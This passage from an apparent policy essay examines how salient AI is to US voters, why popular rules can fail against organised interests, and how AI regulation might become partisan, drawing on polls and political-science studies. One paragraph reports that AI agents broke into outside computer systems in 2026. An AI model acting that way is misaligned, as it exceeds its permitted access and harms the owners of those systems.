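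Voters worry more about AI's effect on other people's jobs than on their own. In the March poll, 59 percent of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates over five years, while 7 percent expected the reverse. But only 31 percent of employed voters were worried about losing their own job in that time, the same share as in November 2025. That may limit how strongly people feel about the issue, but it can still matter in elections because voters often judge the national economy as well as their own finances.

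Electricity costs affect people more directly. Daniller and colleagues found that 54 percent of adults were very concerned about the price of electricity, compared with 49 percent about AI's role in the economy and 44 percent about people being unable to find work. Many of those worried about electricity prices may not connect them with AI, but some do. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), a December 2025 survey by Democratic-aligned pollsters, found that higher utility costs were the greatest concern about data centers across party lines. At the time, most voters had heard little or nothing about new data centers being built, and few considered AI a top issue.

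It is harder to tell how much voters care about catastrophic risk. The closest comparison is in the September AP-NORC poll, where respondents rated keeping AI under human control at least as important as protecting workers. This suggests that people don't see loss of control as a fringe concern. But "human control" can mean many things, including control of weapons. In the March poll, 93 percent of voters wanted a human to make the final decision on any military strike that could kill people. Respondents would have rated human control as highly important whether they were thinking of drones or of a superintelligent system.

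None of these surveys has a comparable rating for AI's effect on children, so its rank among the other worries is unknown. Child safety may well be the most emotionally powerful of the four issues, but people who react strongly to a news story about a chatbot and a teenager may not change their vote because of it.

### Has attention risen?

Concern about AI has grown since 2023. Fox News found that 56 percent of voters were extremely or very concerned that year, 63 percent in December 2025 and 66 percent in March 2026. The last 3-point rise is within the margin of error, but the 10-point rise since 2023 is too large to be sampling error. Concern rose in all groups, most among women, voters without a college degree, Democrats and liberals.

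In July 2026, AI companies began to disclose that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Concern about AI seems to have kept growing afterward, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In its poll of September 18–21, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The timing is consistent with the break-ins having alarmed people, but the poll can't separate their effect from that of other AI news that summer.

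Answers to the open-ended question show no comparable rise. In Gallup's monthly *Most Important Problem* table, the share naming technology was 1 percent in April, under 0.5 percent from May to July, and 1 percent in August and September. With samples of about this size, the difference between "under 0.5" and "1" can be two or three people. Attention may have risen slightly after the break-ins, but only back to its April level.

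Answers to the open-ended question can change within weeks of an event, so a slow response doesn't explain this. The share of adults naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5 percent in February to 5 percent in March and 8 percent in April, after the United States went to war with Iran. The share naming immigration doubled from 10 to 20 percent between January and February. The break-ins had no similar effect because too few people considered them the country's main problem.

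### Would a surge of attention last?

Both surges faded, with immigration dropping to 8 percent by May and war in the Middle East to 3 percent by July. The economist Anthony Downs described this kind of pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about public interest in the environment. He called it the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

At first, a problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public gives it little attention. Then a dramatic event suddenly makes people aware of it, and they are confident it can be solved. In the third stage, they realize how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest then declines as people get discouraged or bored, often while another issue is causing alarm. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, although usually more than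 before the cycle began, and the laws and agencies created at the peak may continue to operate.

Gun policy followed a similar pattern over a few months in 2022. Shortly after the May mass shooting at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, 55 percent of voters rated gun policy extremely important, tying it with the economy as the top issue. Gallup (2022) found that this share had dropped 17 points by October, while no other issue changed significantly. Congress had passed a gun violence law in June, which shows that a brief surge in concern can last long enough to pass a law. Some voters may then have felt that the problem had been dealt with, and others may have just moved on.

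Downs thought the issue-attention cycle was most likely when a problem hurts a minority much more than everyone else, when its causes benefit many people or a powerful few, and when it isn't exciting enough to stay in the news. AI partly fits this description. Most workers don't expect to lose their jobs to it, and about half of the voters surveyed by Russell and colleagues used AI tools at least once a week. But it doesn't fit the last condition well, because the technology keeps changing and each new incident gives journalists something different to report.

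Downs also expected alarm and attention to rise together after a dramatic event. Concern about AI instead rose over three years, without a corresponding peak in responses to the open-ended question. Such a gradual rise is less likely to vanish when one story leaves the news, but it hasn't pushed AI ahead of the issues people already vote on.

The clearest sign of a lasting rise would be more attention to AI in quiet months. If the share naming AI jumped from 1 to 8 percent after a serious incident and was still at 5 percent six months later, with no new incident and some other crisis in the news, the change would look durable. A return to 1 percent would mean the surge had passed, even if most people still called AI regulation urgent when asked. Concern that starts with electricity bills or layoffs is more likely to last than concern about a cyberattack by an AI system, because the attack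 may be in the news for a week, while a higher bill comes every month and a layoff can affect a family for years. But concern about bills and layoffs may produce more demand for rules on data centers and jobs than for testing frontier models.

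## Why can a popular policy fail when few voters care about it?

A legislator can lose votes by backing a rule that most voters support. Suppose 70 percent of the electorate supports a rule and 30 percent opposes it, but only 2 percent of the supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 5 percent of the opponents. Backing the rule then gains the legislator 1.4 percent of the electorate (2 percent of 70 percent) and loses 1.5 percent (5 percent of 30 percent), for a net loss of 0.1 percent.

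If the share of supporters whose vote depends on the rule rises to 4 percent, backing the rule gains 2.8 points and still loses 1.5. It now wins votes overall, even though nobody has changed sides and the poll result is the same.

Opponents find it harder to outweigh a larger majority. With 70 percent support, opponents must be more than 2.3 times as likely as supporters to base their vote on the issue. With 80 percent support they must be more than 4 times as likely, and with 90 percent more than 9 times. But a legislator in a safe seat may worry more about the party primary than about the whole electorate. If 55 percent of primary voters support the rule, opponents need to be just over 1.2 times as likely as supporters to base their vote on it.

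These sums count only votes that would change, so a supporter who would have voted for the legislator anyway adds nothing. Party loyalty probably keeps the real percentages small, and legislators have to guess them.

### What money and lobbying add

Suppose that 3 percent of supporters would now choose a candidate based on the rule. Backing it gains the legislator 2.1 points and loses 1.5, for a net gain of 0.6. Then an industry that opposes the rule threatens an advertising campaign that would take 1 point from the legislator. Backing the rule now loses 0.4 points overall. The advertisements can be about taxes or crime, so the industry doesn't have to persuade anyone that the rule is bad. If the legislator believes the threat, the industry may not have to buy the advertisements at all. Spending records, including those of the AI industry's super PACs, can therefore understate money's influence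 on legislators.

Lobbyists can also change the legislator's estimate of what voters want. If they convince the legislator that only half the district supports the rule, backing it appears to gain 1.5 points and lose 2.5, for a net loss of one point. Backing it would really have produced a net gain of 0.6 points.

### Why the opponents are often better organized

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake often organizes better than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. A rule might cost five companies $100 million each per year and give 200 million adults benefits worth $5 each. The benefits would total $1 billion, twice the costs. A company could expect to gain by spending $10 million on lobbying if that raised the chance of defeating the rule by more than 10 percentage points. An adult who spent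 an evening writing to Congress would give up more than $5 worth of time and have almost no effect on the result.

That adult also gets the $5 if other people's letters get the rule passed. Olson called this free riding, and he thought it would keep most large groups from organizing even when every member wanted the same thing. The exceptions usually offer members something that outsiders can't have, such as insurance or a professional journal, or they make membership compulsory.

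Business can still lose under Olson's argument, because companies can be on both sides of a bill and a small group of citizens can also have a lot at stake. People who live next to a proposed data center are such a group, while the people a model-testing rule would protect from a catastrophe include nearly everyone. Olson's theory doesn't easily explain why many people give time and money to causes that bring them no private benefit. Some of them enjoy taking part or see the cause as part of who they are.

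*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, examines when organized business gets its way. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, one company buys another whose managers oppose the sale. Takeovers can lead to layoffs and reorganizations, but the public rarely takes an interest in the rules that govern them. Politicians therefore left the subject largely to organized managers, who knew more about it. Culpepper thought that the managers' expertise, and the deference it earned them, mattered more than campaign donations.

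He called this "quiet politics" and contrasted it with executive pay, which makes voters angry. Once many voters care about an issue, politicians compete for their approval, and business expertise counts for less. The same industry should therefore have more influence over an obscure rule than over a well-known one. Case studies from a few countries can't show how large the difference usually is, but the idea applies easily to AI, where officials often need a company's own engineers to explain what a safety test can detect. Even if a public outcry produced a law requiring tests, an agency would still have to decide what counts as passing, probably after most voters had stopped paying attention.

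### Getting onto the agenda

Most proposals fail because Congress never takes them up. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people involved in federal health and transportation policy to explain why officials take up some issues and ignore others. He described three mostly independent processes, which he called streams. In the first, a crisis or a change in a statistic convinces officials that a condition is a problem. In the second, specialists develop and revise proposals, often for years. The third is political change, such as elections and shifts in the national mood.

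A "policy window" opens when a problem, a proposal and a favorable political moment coincide, and it usually closes quickly. Advocates with a finished proposal can attach it to the new problem, while those who start drafting after the crisis may be too late. Public attention can open a window, but it can't supply the proposal or the votes. Kingdon's account is easier to use in hindsight than in advance, because almost any law that passed had all three. It is most useful for explaining why a policy failed, since it helps identify which of the three was missing.

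### How often majorities get what they want

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated public support in each state for 39 policies in areas such as abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. States were much more likely to have a policy if more of their residents supported it, but policy matched majority opinion only half the time.

Both findings can be true. Suppose that states with 60 percent support for a policy adopt it 20 percent of the time, and that states with 80 percent support adopt it 60 percent of the time. More support makes adoption more likely, but if the two groups have the same number of states, the majority gets its way in only 40 percent of all the states.

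Policy matched opinion more often on salient issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* followed up with newer data on seven prominent health and immigration policies and found that the match had improved somewhat. States were also more likely to move toward the majority's position when the majority was larger. This fits the vote-balance example, though prominent issues may differ in other ways, such as being easier to understand.

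A policy that few voters care about can still match public opinion if officials and organized groups happen to want the same thing as the public. In a thesis comparing state policies enacted between 2018 and 2022 with public opinion, Persano found that policy was most responsive to opinion on prominent moral issues such as abortion and gun control. But several technical policies classed as low-salience, including Medicaid expansion and renewable energy mandates, matched majority opinion more often. That classification is debatable for Medicaid expansion, which was a well-known party fight in many states.

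Individual legislators' votes match majority opinion more often than the policies they produce do. Matsusaka (2025) found that state legislators voted with majority opinion 66 percent of the time. An earlier version of the study, Matsusaka (2024), describes 4,094 votes on 32 laws in nine states where citizens can petition to hold a referendum on a law. The data include only laws that came to a vote. If leaders keep a popular bill off the floor, the majority doesn't get it, even though no legislator voted against it.

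### Do organized interests outweigh the public?

The best-known study of this question in Congress is by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). They collected 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed federal policy changes. For each change, they estimated support among average citizens (those with median incomes) and affluent people (those at the 90th income percentile), recorded which sides major interest groups took, and checked whether the change happened within four years. In a statistical model that included all three groups, the estimated effect on whether a change happened was 0.76 for affluent people, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and news stories about the study described the United States as an oligarchy.

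Bashir (2015) showed that the method could easily miss real influence. People with median and high incomes mostly want the same policies, so it is hard to tell which group the government is following. In simulated data where average citizens had a true effect of about 0.4, the method estimated essentially zero in more than 20 percent of trials. Bashir also found that affluent people often failed to get what they wanted. Changes favored by at least 80 percent of affluent people happened 52 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for changes favored by at least 80 percent of median-income people.

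Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that it cannot show whether policy follows one income group rather than another. Enns had earlier argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that middle-income and affluent people often rank policies in the same order, which leaves less room for unequal treatment. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, disputed that this answer was adequate.

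In the new analysis, Enns treated the public as a single group and compared it with interest groups. The estimated effect was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups, on a different scale from the 2014 figures. The difference between the public and business was not statistically significant. These results undercut the claim that citizens have no influence but support the claim that organized business has a lot. They may understate business influence on obscure subjects, because the data cover only policies that a pollster thought worth asking about.

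### What congressional offices think voters want

Legislators can respond only to the public opinion they perceive. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in August 2016. They asked the staffers what percentage of people in their member's district or state would agree with each of five policies, then compared the guesses with estimates from large opinion surveys.

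Ninety-one percent of the staffers underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. On repeal of the Affordable Care Act, every Democratic staffer guessed too low and nearly every Republican guessed too high, which suggests they were partly projecting their own views onto their constituents. Staffers who had more contact with business and conservative groups, relative to liberal and mass-membership groups, were less accurate.

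The researchers also used a list experiment, a way of asking about things people may not want to admit. One random group of staffers saw a list of statements and said how many were true of them, without saying which. Another group saw the same list plus a statement that they had changed their opinion about legislation after an organization gave their member a campaign contribution. The second group's average count was about 0.45 higher, so presumably about 45 percent of staffers had done this. In another experiment, staffers were more likely to treat a letter from a business as representative of constituents than a letter from ordinary constituents.

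Only 101 staffers from 91 offices took part, a response rate of 9.6 percent, so the 45 percent figure is imprecise. Careless guessing would also push the gun estimates down, because if true support is 85 percent, a guess can be 85 points too low but at most 15 points too high. Careless guessing doesn't explain the health care errors as easily, because they went in opposite directions for the two parties.

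Offices try to follow public opinion. The offices the researchers interviewed generally logged every call, email and letter, and staff used the totals when advising on a vote. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that offices also seek out constituents' views. But a tally of calls counts only the people who cared enough to call. If 2 percent of supporters and 5 percent of opponents phoned about the rule in the opening example, the office would log slightly more calls against it than for it.

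### Background checks for gun buyers

Federal law requires licensed gun dealers to run background checks on buyers, but many private sellers don't have to. A universal requirement would cover nearly all sales. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues estimated that support for background checks ranged from 73 to 95 percent across the districts and states they studied. In April 2013, four months after the mass shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, a proposal to extend checks to gun shows and online sales got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. The House passed broader bills in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate voted on neither.

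The difference in how strongly each side cares explains this better than lack of attention, which can't be the cause given how highly voters ranked gun policy after the Uvalde shooting in 2022. Gun-rights groups have many members who follow the issue closely, and the firearms industry has a direct financial stake. Opponents could hardly be nine times as likely as supporters to vote on the issue nationwide, but they don't have to be, because a Republican senator from a rural state answers first to primary voters, many of whom own guns, and 41 senators in that position can block a bill.

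Support may also be weaker than it appears in polls. In 2016, Maine voters rejected a ballot measure requiring background checks on most private gun sales, with 48 percent in favor, and Nevada voters approved one by less than a percentage point. Washington State had passed a similar measure more easily in 2014, with 59 percent. People who like the idea of background checks may oppose a specific measure after a campaign criticizes it. A staffer who guesses 55 percent support where a poll finds 85 may therefore be closer to how a vote would turn out.

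That surge of attention made it possible to pass a gun law in June 2022, with votes from fifteen Republican senators. The law strengthened checks on buyers under 21 and clarified which sellers need a dealer's license, but it left out universal checks, which would have lost it Republican votes.

### General data privacy

The United States has federal privacy laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical records and information about young children, but no general law on what companies may do with personal data. The public appears to want one. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 72 percent of adults wanted more regulation of how companies use personal information, including 68 percent of Republicans and 78 percent of Democrats.

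In July 2022, a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor. Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would weaken protections in California, and Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, withheld her support. In 2024, Cantwell and the House committee's Republican chair proposed a joint bill. House Republican leaders objected, and the committee canceled its vote. Throughout, legislators disagreed about whether to override state laws and whether to let individuals sue companies.

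Culpepper's theory explains much of this. Few voters choose a candidate over data privacy, so leaders could let the bills die without much risk of punishment, while companies had strong reasons to follow the details. But business power is only part of the explanation. Pelosi and Cantwell wanted stronger rules than the 2022 bill offered, and some companies wanted a federal law to replace the growing number of state ones. Low salience removed the pressure to settle. If voters had been angry that Congress had done nothing, they might have punished each side for holding out.

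The threat of a ballot measure put this kind of pressure on companies in California. In 2018, a real estate developer named Alastair Mactaggart gathered enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the state ballot. Companies had to bargain with him or face an expensive public campaign and, if they lost, a law that would be hard to amend. That June, legislators unanimously passed a privacy law in exchange for Mactaggart withdrawing the measure. Virginia passed its own law in 2021 without any such threat. Reuters reported that the text had come from Amazon, and the law was generally friendlier to business than California's.

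### When being ignored helps

The writers Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued in 2021 that obscurity often helps a bill. Their "Secret Congress" thesis is that members of the minority party have good reason to block a well-known bill, because its passage would make the president look successful, and that members who support it may face a primary challenge for helping the other side. A bill that nobody has heard of poses neither problem, so the parties can negotiate over its contents. Their examples include a 2015 ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics and a law passed at the end of 2020 that cracked down on anonymous shell companies.

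Research on Congress supports part of this argument. The political scientist Frances Lee found that Senate parties vote further apart on an issue when the president champions it. In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Lee showed that most new laws still pass with substantial support from the minority party, despite decades of growing polarization. Majority parties that pursue partisan programs usually fail or make large concessions to win votes from the other side. This shows that bipartisan support matters, but not that a lack of attention creates it.

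Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* suggests that bipartisan bills may be obscure because they are bipartisan, since journalists write less about bills on which everyone agrees. The article also cites the 2021 infrastructure law, which passed the Senate with votes from both parties despite heavy coverage. The 2022 gun law is another counterexample to the idea that bipartisanship requires obscurity. A list of little-noticed bills that passed also omits the many that failed. Congress enacts only a few percent of the bills that members introduce, and most of the rest die without any coverage.

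Whether low public attention helps a bill probably depends on who opposes it. Several large cosmetics companies had already promised to stop using microbeads, and the federal ban spared them from having to follow differing state bans. The ban faced no strong industry opposition, so publicity could only have given the parties something to fight about. The shell company law had business opponents, but banks and law enforcement groups supported it. It also proved easy to weaken. In March 2025, the Treasury Department exempted American companies from the law's central reporting requirement, and few voters noticed.

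If an organized industry opposes a bill and no comparable group supports it, a lack of public attention mostly helps the industry. Supporters then need that attention to make inaction politically risky for legislators, as Mactaggart did in California. Attention works best when voters in both parties want action. If voters divide by party instead, attention gives the minority party a reason to filibuster, and a bill that would have died unnoticed in committee can instead fail publicly on the Senate floor.

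A handful of companies would bear most of the costs of a strict AI testing rule and would have reason to fight it, so it is unlikely to pass while few voters are paying attention. A weaker rule that replaced state laws might pass quietly, because those companies could prefer it to the laws they face now. Supporters of the stricter rule would need more voters to pay attention, but it could also fail if Republicans came to see it as a Democratic cause.

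## How does a new technical issue become partisan?

Partisan sorting can leave total support for a rule unchanged. Suppose 60 of 100 Democrats and 60 of 100 Republicans want AI companies to test their models, and a few years later 90 of the Democrats and 30 of the Republicans do. Total support is 60 percent both times, but the gap between the parties has grown from zero to 60 points.

A bill that needs votes from both parties is now less likely to pass. In a state where 60 percent of voters are Republicans and 40 percent are Democrats, 54 percent would still favor the rule after the change, so a Republican senator could back it and still side with most of the state's voters. But support among the senator's primary voters would have halved. If every senator followed the voters of their own party, all 100 would have voted for the bill before the change, and only the Democrats would after it.

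The same poll numbers can result from different changes. Thirty Democrats may have come to favor the rule while 30 Republicans turned against it. Or nobody may have changed their mind about the rule, and 30 Republican supporters became Democrats while 30 Democratic opponents became Republicans. Researchers can tell which happened only by surveying the same people again. Hardly anyone is likely to leave a party over a technical issue that few voters care about, so on AI, at least in the short run, people would probably change their views rather than their party. Researchers disagree about what changes people's views.

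### When politicians take sides first

Most issues never divide the parties. *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1986) explains how a few do by tracing how racial desegregation came to separate Democrats from Republicans. In this process, which Carmines and Stimson called issue evolution, politicians start to take different positions, and voters notice the difference. Voters who care about the issue then begin to feel warmer toward one party and colder toward the other. People's party and their opinion on the issue come to match only after that.

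In the late 1940s, Republicans in Congress voted more liberally on race than Democrats, many of whom came from the segregated South. By 1980, the parties had swapped positions. The change in Congress began after the 1958 elections. When a national survey asked in 1960 which party was more likely to ensure that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, about 23 percent named the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans, and 56 percent saw no difference. Voters began to tell the parties apart only shortly before the 1964 election, some five years after the change in Congress began.

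Feelings about the parties changed at about the same time. Carmines and Stimson compared the people with the most liberal and most conservative views on desegregation. In 1956 and 1960, both groups liked the two parties about equally well. After 1964, the liberals clearly preferred the Democrats and the conservatives clearly preferred the Republicans. Carmines and Stimson expected the match between party and opinion to keep tightening for years as new voters replaced old ones. They also thought that many issues cause only a brief surge of party conflict and then lose their electoral importance. A single campaign in which the parties fight over AI would therefore not show that issue evolution was under way.

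The order of events doesn't prove that politicians caused the change among voters. The civil rights movement put pressure on both, and politicians may have reacted sooner. In *Racial Realignment* (2016), the political scientist Eric Schickler used older polls to show that northern Democratic voters were already more liberal on civil rights than northern Republicans by the 1940s, long before the national party leaders took clear positions, which suggests that the leaders were partly following their own voters.

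Kyle Saunders, another political scientist, makes a broader version of this objection in *AIPolitics 18*. He and Alan Abramowitz have argued since 1998 that as the parties became more clearly liberal and conservative, voters who already had consistent views moved to the party that matched them, and that party leaders did not change voters' positions. This is the party-switching version of the example above, and switching parties probably takes a much bigger disagreement than one about AI testing.

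Voters' opinions on one issue can also determine which side each party takes on the next. Neil O'Brian, interviewed by the Niskanen Center about the book *Roots of Polarization*, asked why parties that once held mixed views on abortion and gun control split over them. In his account, racial conservatives joined the Republican coalition before abortion became a national political fight. Many of them already opposed abortion, so Republican politicians could gain voters by opposing it too. Politicians choosing a side on AI might likewise consider what their voters already believe about technology companies, work and religion.

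### How readily voters follow their party

Lenz (2012) found in *Follow the Leader?* that voters often choose a politician first and then adopt the politician's view on an issue. In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush and Al Gore argued over whether workers should be able to invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. By the end, voters' views on the proposal matched their voting intentions more closely. Surveys taken only then would suggest that the issue had won votes. But Lenz used surveys that interviewed the same people several times, and the earlier interviews showed that people who already preferred one candidate had learned his position and adopted it.

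Real policies can move voters in the same way. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two welfare reforms in Finland and found that voters' preferences shifted when the party they supported started a reform. Cutting benefits is usually unpopular and, unlike AI testing, can cost voters money. If party loyalty can soften opposition to benefit cuts, it could presumably move opinion on a rule whose costs fall mainly on a few companies.

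Experiments isolate the effect of the party's position more cleanly. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave strongly liberal and strongly conservative students what looked like a newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. In one version, a family with one child would receive almost $800 a month, along with medical insurance, job training and other help. In the other, the family would receive $250 a month, with a lifetime limit of a year and a half. Half the readers of each version were told that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the proposal, and the other half were told the reverse.

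On a scale from 1 to 7, liberal students rated the proposal 5.5 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.2 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.5 when Republicans supported it and 2.7 when Democrats did. Liberals were no more inclined than conservatives to prefer the generous version. When asked what had shaped their views, the students gave the most weight to the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government, and much less to what a typical Democrat or Republican believes.

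The experiment was small, with 72 students in the final analysis, and its design made it easy to follow the party. The reports students read described the parties as almost unanimous and quoted politicians explaining why the policy fitted or offended their party's values, so students got an argument along with the party label. The parties are less united on AI. But Cohen expected party positions to matter most when people can interpret a policy in several ways. A Republican, for example, could see a rule on AI testing as protecting families from powerful companies or as giving bureaucrats control over private business.

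Students of both ideologies also responded somewhat better when a party acted out of character. They rated the generous plan higher than the harsh one when Republicans supported it. They rated the harsh plan higher when Democrats supported it, but this effect was weaker and might have been chance. If the same is true of AI, people would respond better to a strict rule if Republicans sponsored it than if Democrats did, but Cohen had not predicted this result, and it needs to be tested separately.

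People's party and ideology usually favor the same position, so it is hard to tell which one they are following. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, got around this by using issues on which Trump had taken both a liberal and a conservative position. They randomly divided about 1,300 Americans into three groups, according to *Does political party trump ideology?*, an article from their university, BYU. One group answered questions about issues such as immigration, guns and the minimum wage without hearing about Trump. Before giving their own views, the second group heard about a liberal position Trump had taken, such as support for a minimum wage above $10 an hour, and the third heard about a conservative one.

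Many people moved toward whichever position they had heard was Trump's. This was most common among strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives. The result for conservatives is the most surprising, since they followed Trump even when he took the liberal side. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty moved opinion more than ideological principle did.

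That suggests Republican opinion on AI could move in either direction. If Trump's "hoax" post turned some Republicans against regulation, an endorsement of testing could win some of them back. But participants answered right after reading Trump's view, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last. It also tested only Trump, who has an unusual hold on his party's voters. A Senate leader or a Democratic candidate for president might have much less influence.

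Knowing more about a policy can weaken the effect. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes two large experiments in which Ryan McKay and a colleague gave some American adults factual details about policies and put others in conditions that required more mental effort. The details made people less likely to follow their party, but the extra effort made no measurable difference. Few voters will read the details of an AI bill, so most will probably encounter it as Cohen's students did, with party positions and slogans attached.

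People's views on moral issues can also shape which party they identify with. *Policy basis of group sentiments* cites a 2017 study by Goren and Chapp that found this effect for culture-war issues. Few people feel as strongly about auditing AI models as they do about abortion. They might feel more strongly about AI companions for children, or about machines replacing people.

### Why a president's support can divide Congress

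Members of Congress can split over an issue even if neither their voters nor their principles require it. In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), Frances Lee argued that many fights between the parties come from competition for power. That competition gives senators in the opposing party a reason to resist a president's bill they might have accepted from someone else.

In *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), Lee analyzed Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that a president's support pushes the parties further apart. Presidents might pick subjects on which the parties already disagree, so Lee compared votes on similar subjects that were and were not part of the president's agenda. This comparison can't rule out every other explanation. For example, the division might come from the contents of the president's bills, if they are more one-sided than other bills on the same subject.

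The effect seems to be largest on technical issues. Casey Dreier, director of space policy at the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, summarized Lee's findings in *Does Presidential Intervention Undermine Consensus for NASA?* (2016). The president's involvement added the most partisanship to space, science and technology, and little to economic or social issues, where the parties already disagreed sharply. Dreier saw the same pattern in how the opposing party received plans for human spaceflight from George H. W. Bush, George W. Bush and Barack Obama.

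The parties have not yet settled their positions on AI either, so by this logic a president could divide them a great deal, largely regardless of which side the president took. Trump's resistance to regulation gives Republicans a reason to vote against a Democratic safety bill. A Democratic president who made AI safety a priority might lose the votes of some Republicans who had supported testing.

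### Risks that threaten a group's values

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that people can divide over a risk without prompting from a party leader. Under the theory of cultural cognition, people tend to accept or doubt evidence of a danger depending on whether it fits their group's values. For example, someone who prizes individual enterprise has a reason to dismiss warnings about industry, because taking them seriously would justify restricting it, while someone who blames industry for inequality has a reason to believe them.

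Kahan measured these values on two scales. One contrasts people who accept social hierarchy with those who favor equality, and the other contrasts people who think individuals should look after themselves with those who give more responsibility to the community. Kahan argued that intelligent people reason this way because one voter's mistaken belief about a technology has almost no effect on public policy, but a voter who disagrees with friends and colleagues can lose their respect.

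In 2009, Kahan and colleagues tested the theory on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. They surveyed more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about it. People who received no information had similar opinions whatever their values, but those who read a short, balanced account of possible risks and benefits divided along cultural lines. In McKay's experiments, by contrast, information made people more independent of their party, but McKay gave people details of a policy, while Kahan gave them reasons to hope for or fear a technology. Explaining an AI bill to voters might therefore reduce party influence, while explaining AI's dangers might divide cultural groups further.

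The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found in the 1990s that similar measures of cultural values explained only a small part of the differences in how people perceived risks. Sander van der Linden, another psychologist, argued in 2016 that cultural cognition is close to circular. Kahan asks people, for example, whether the government interferes too much in everyday life. If their answers predict opposition to regulation, one political opinion may only be predicting another.

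In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a different problem with much of the research on politically biased reasoning, which is that people with different values usually start with different beliefs. Someone who has long trusted companies to correct their mistakes may be more skeptical of a warning about nanotechnology than someone who has not, and both could be reasoning honestly from what they already believed. The nanotechnology experiment shows that balanced information can divide people with different values, but it can't show that group loyalty is the reason.

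Kahan's theory is also hard to apply to AI in advance. An individualist might defend AI companies against regulators, or fear that the same companies will use AI to watch and control people. Until people connect AI with one of these stories, their values don't determine which side they should take.

### What happened to early AI bills in the states

Most of this research concerns issues on which the parties already had known positions. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied AI when many politicians had barely thought about it. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states had completed their survey by early 2022. They also examined how Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed laws regulating particular uses of AI between 2019 and 2022.

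About 65 percent of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI right away than to wait, and 96 percent supported managing it carefully. The table shows the results for which Jacobson and colleagues reported a percentage for each party.

| View of state legislators, 2021–22 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
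| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight or self-regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of labor | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalized recommendations, as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

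The parties differed less over whether AI was risky than over how much power to give the government. Republicans were 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's expertise in AI, although only 8 percent of Republicans preferred to let the industry regulate itself. Among particular uses of AI, the parties differed most on policing and weapons, which they had disagreed about long before AI. Republicans also gave much more weight than Democrats to the advice of private companies, but the two parties were about equally willing to listen to academics on AI's ethical effects or national security.

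Only about 2 percent of the legislators replied, and those who did may have been more interested in AI than the rest. Republicans were 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all state legislators. The sample included nobody from Texas or from California, where much of the AI industry is. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a gap between the parties generally has to reach about 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gaps on policing, weapons and formal regulation are larger than that. The small gaps on privacy and ethical risk don't show that the parties agreed, because a sample this small could easily miss a real difference of 10 or 15 points.

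Jacobson and colleagues used the survey and the state laws to identify four "partisan triggers," features of a debate that can set off party conflict: how politicians define the problem, what policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which policy area they place the issue in.

Idaho's law shows how much the definition of the problem can matter. In 2019, legislators considered regulating the tools that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that these tools were free of bias, and supporters warned of racial discrimination. Some legislators doubted that the problem existed, and the bill narrowly cleared committee. Its Republican sponsor then dropped the bias requirement but kept one that opened the tools' records to public inspection. The legislature passed that version unanimously.

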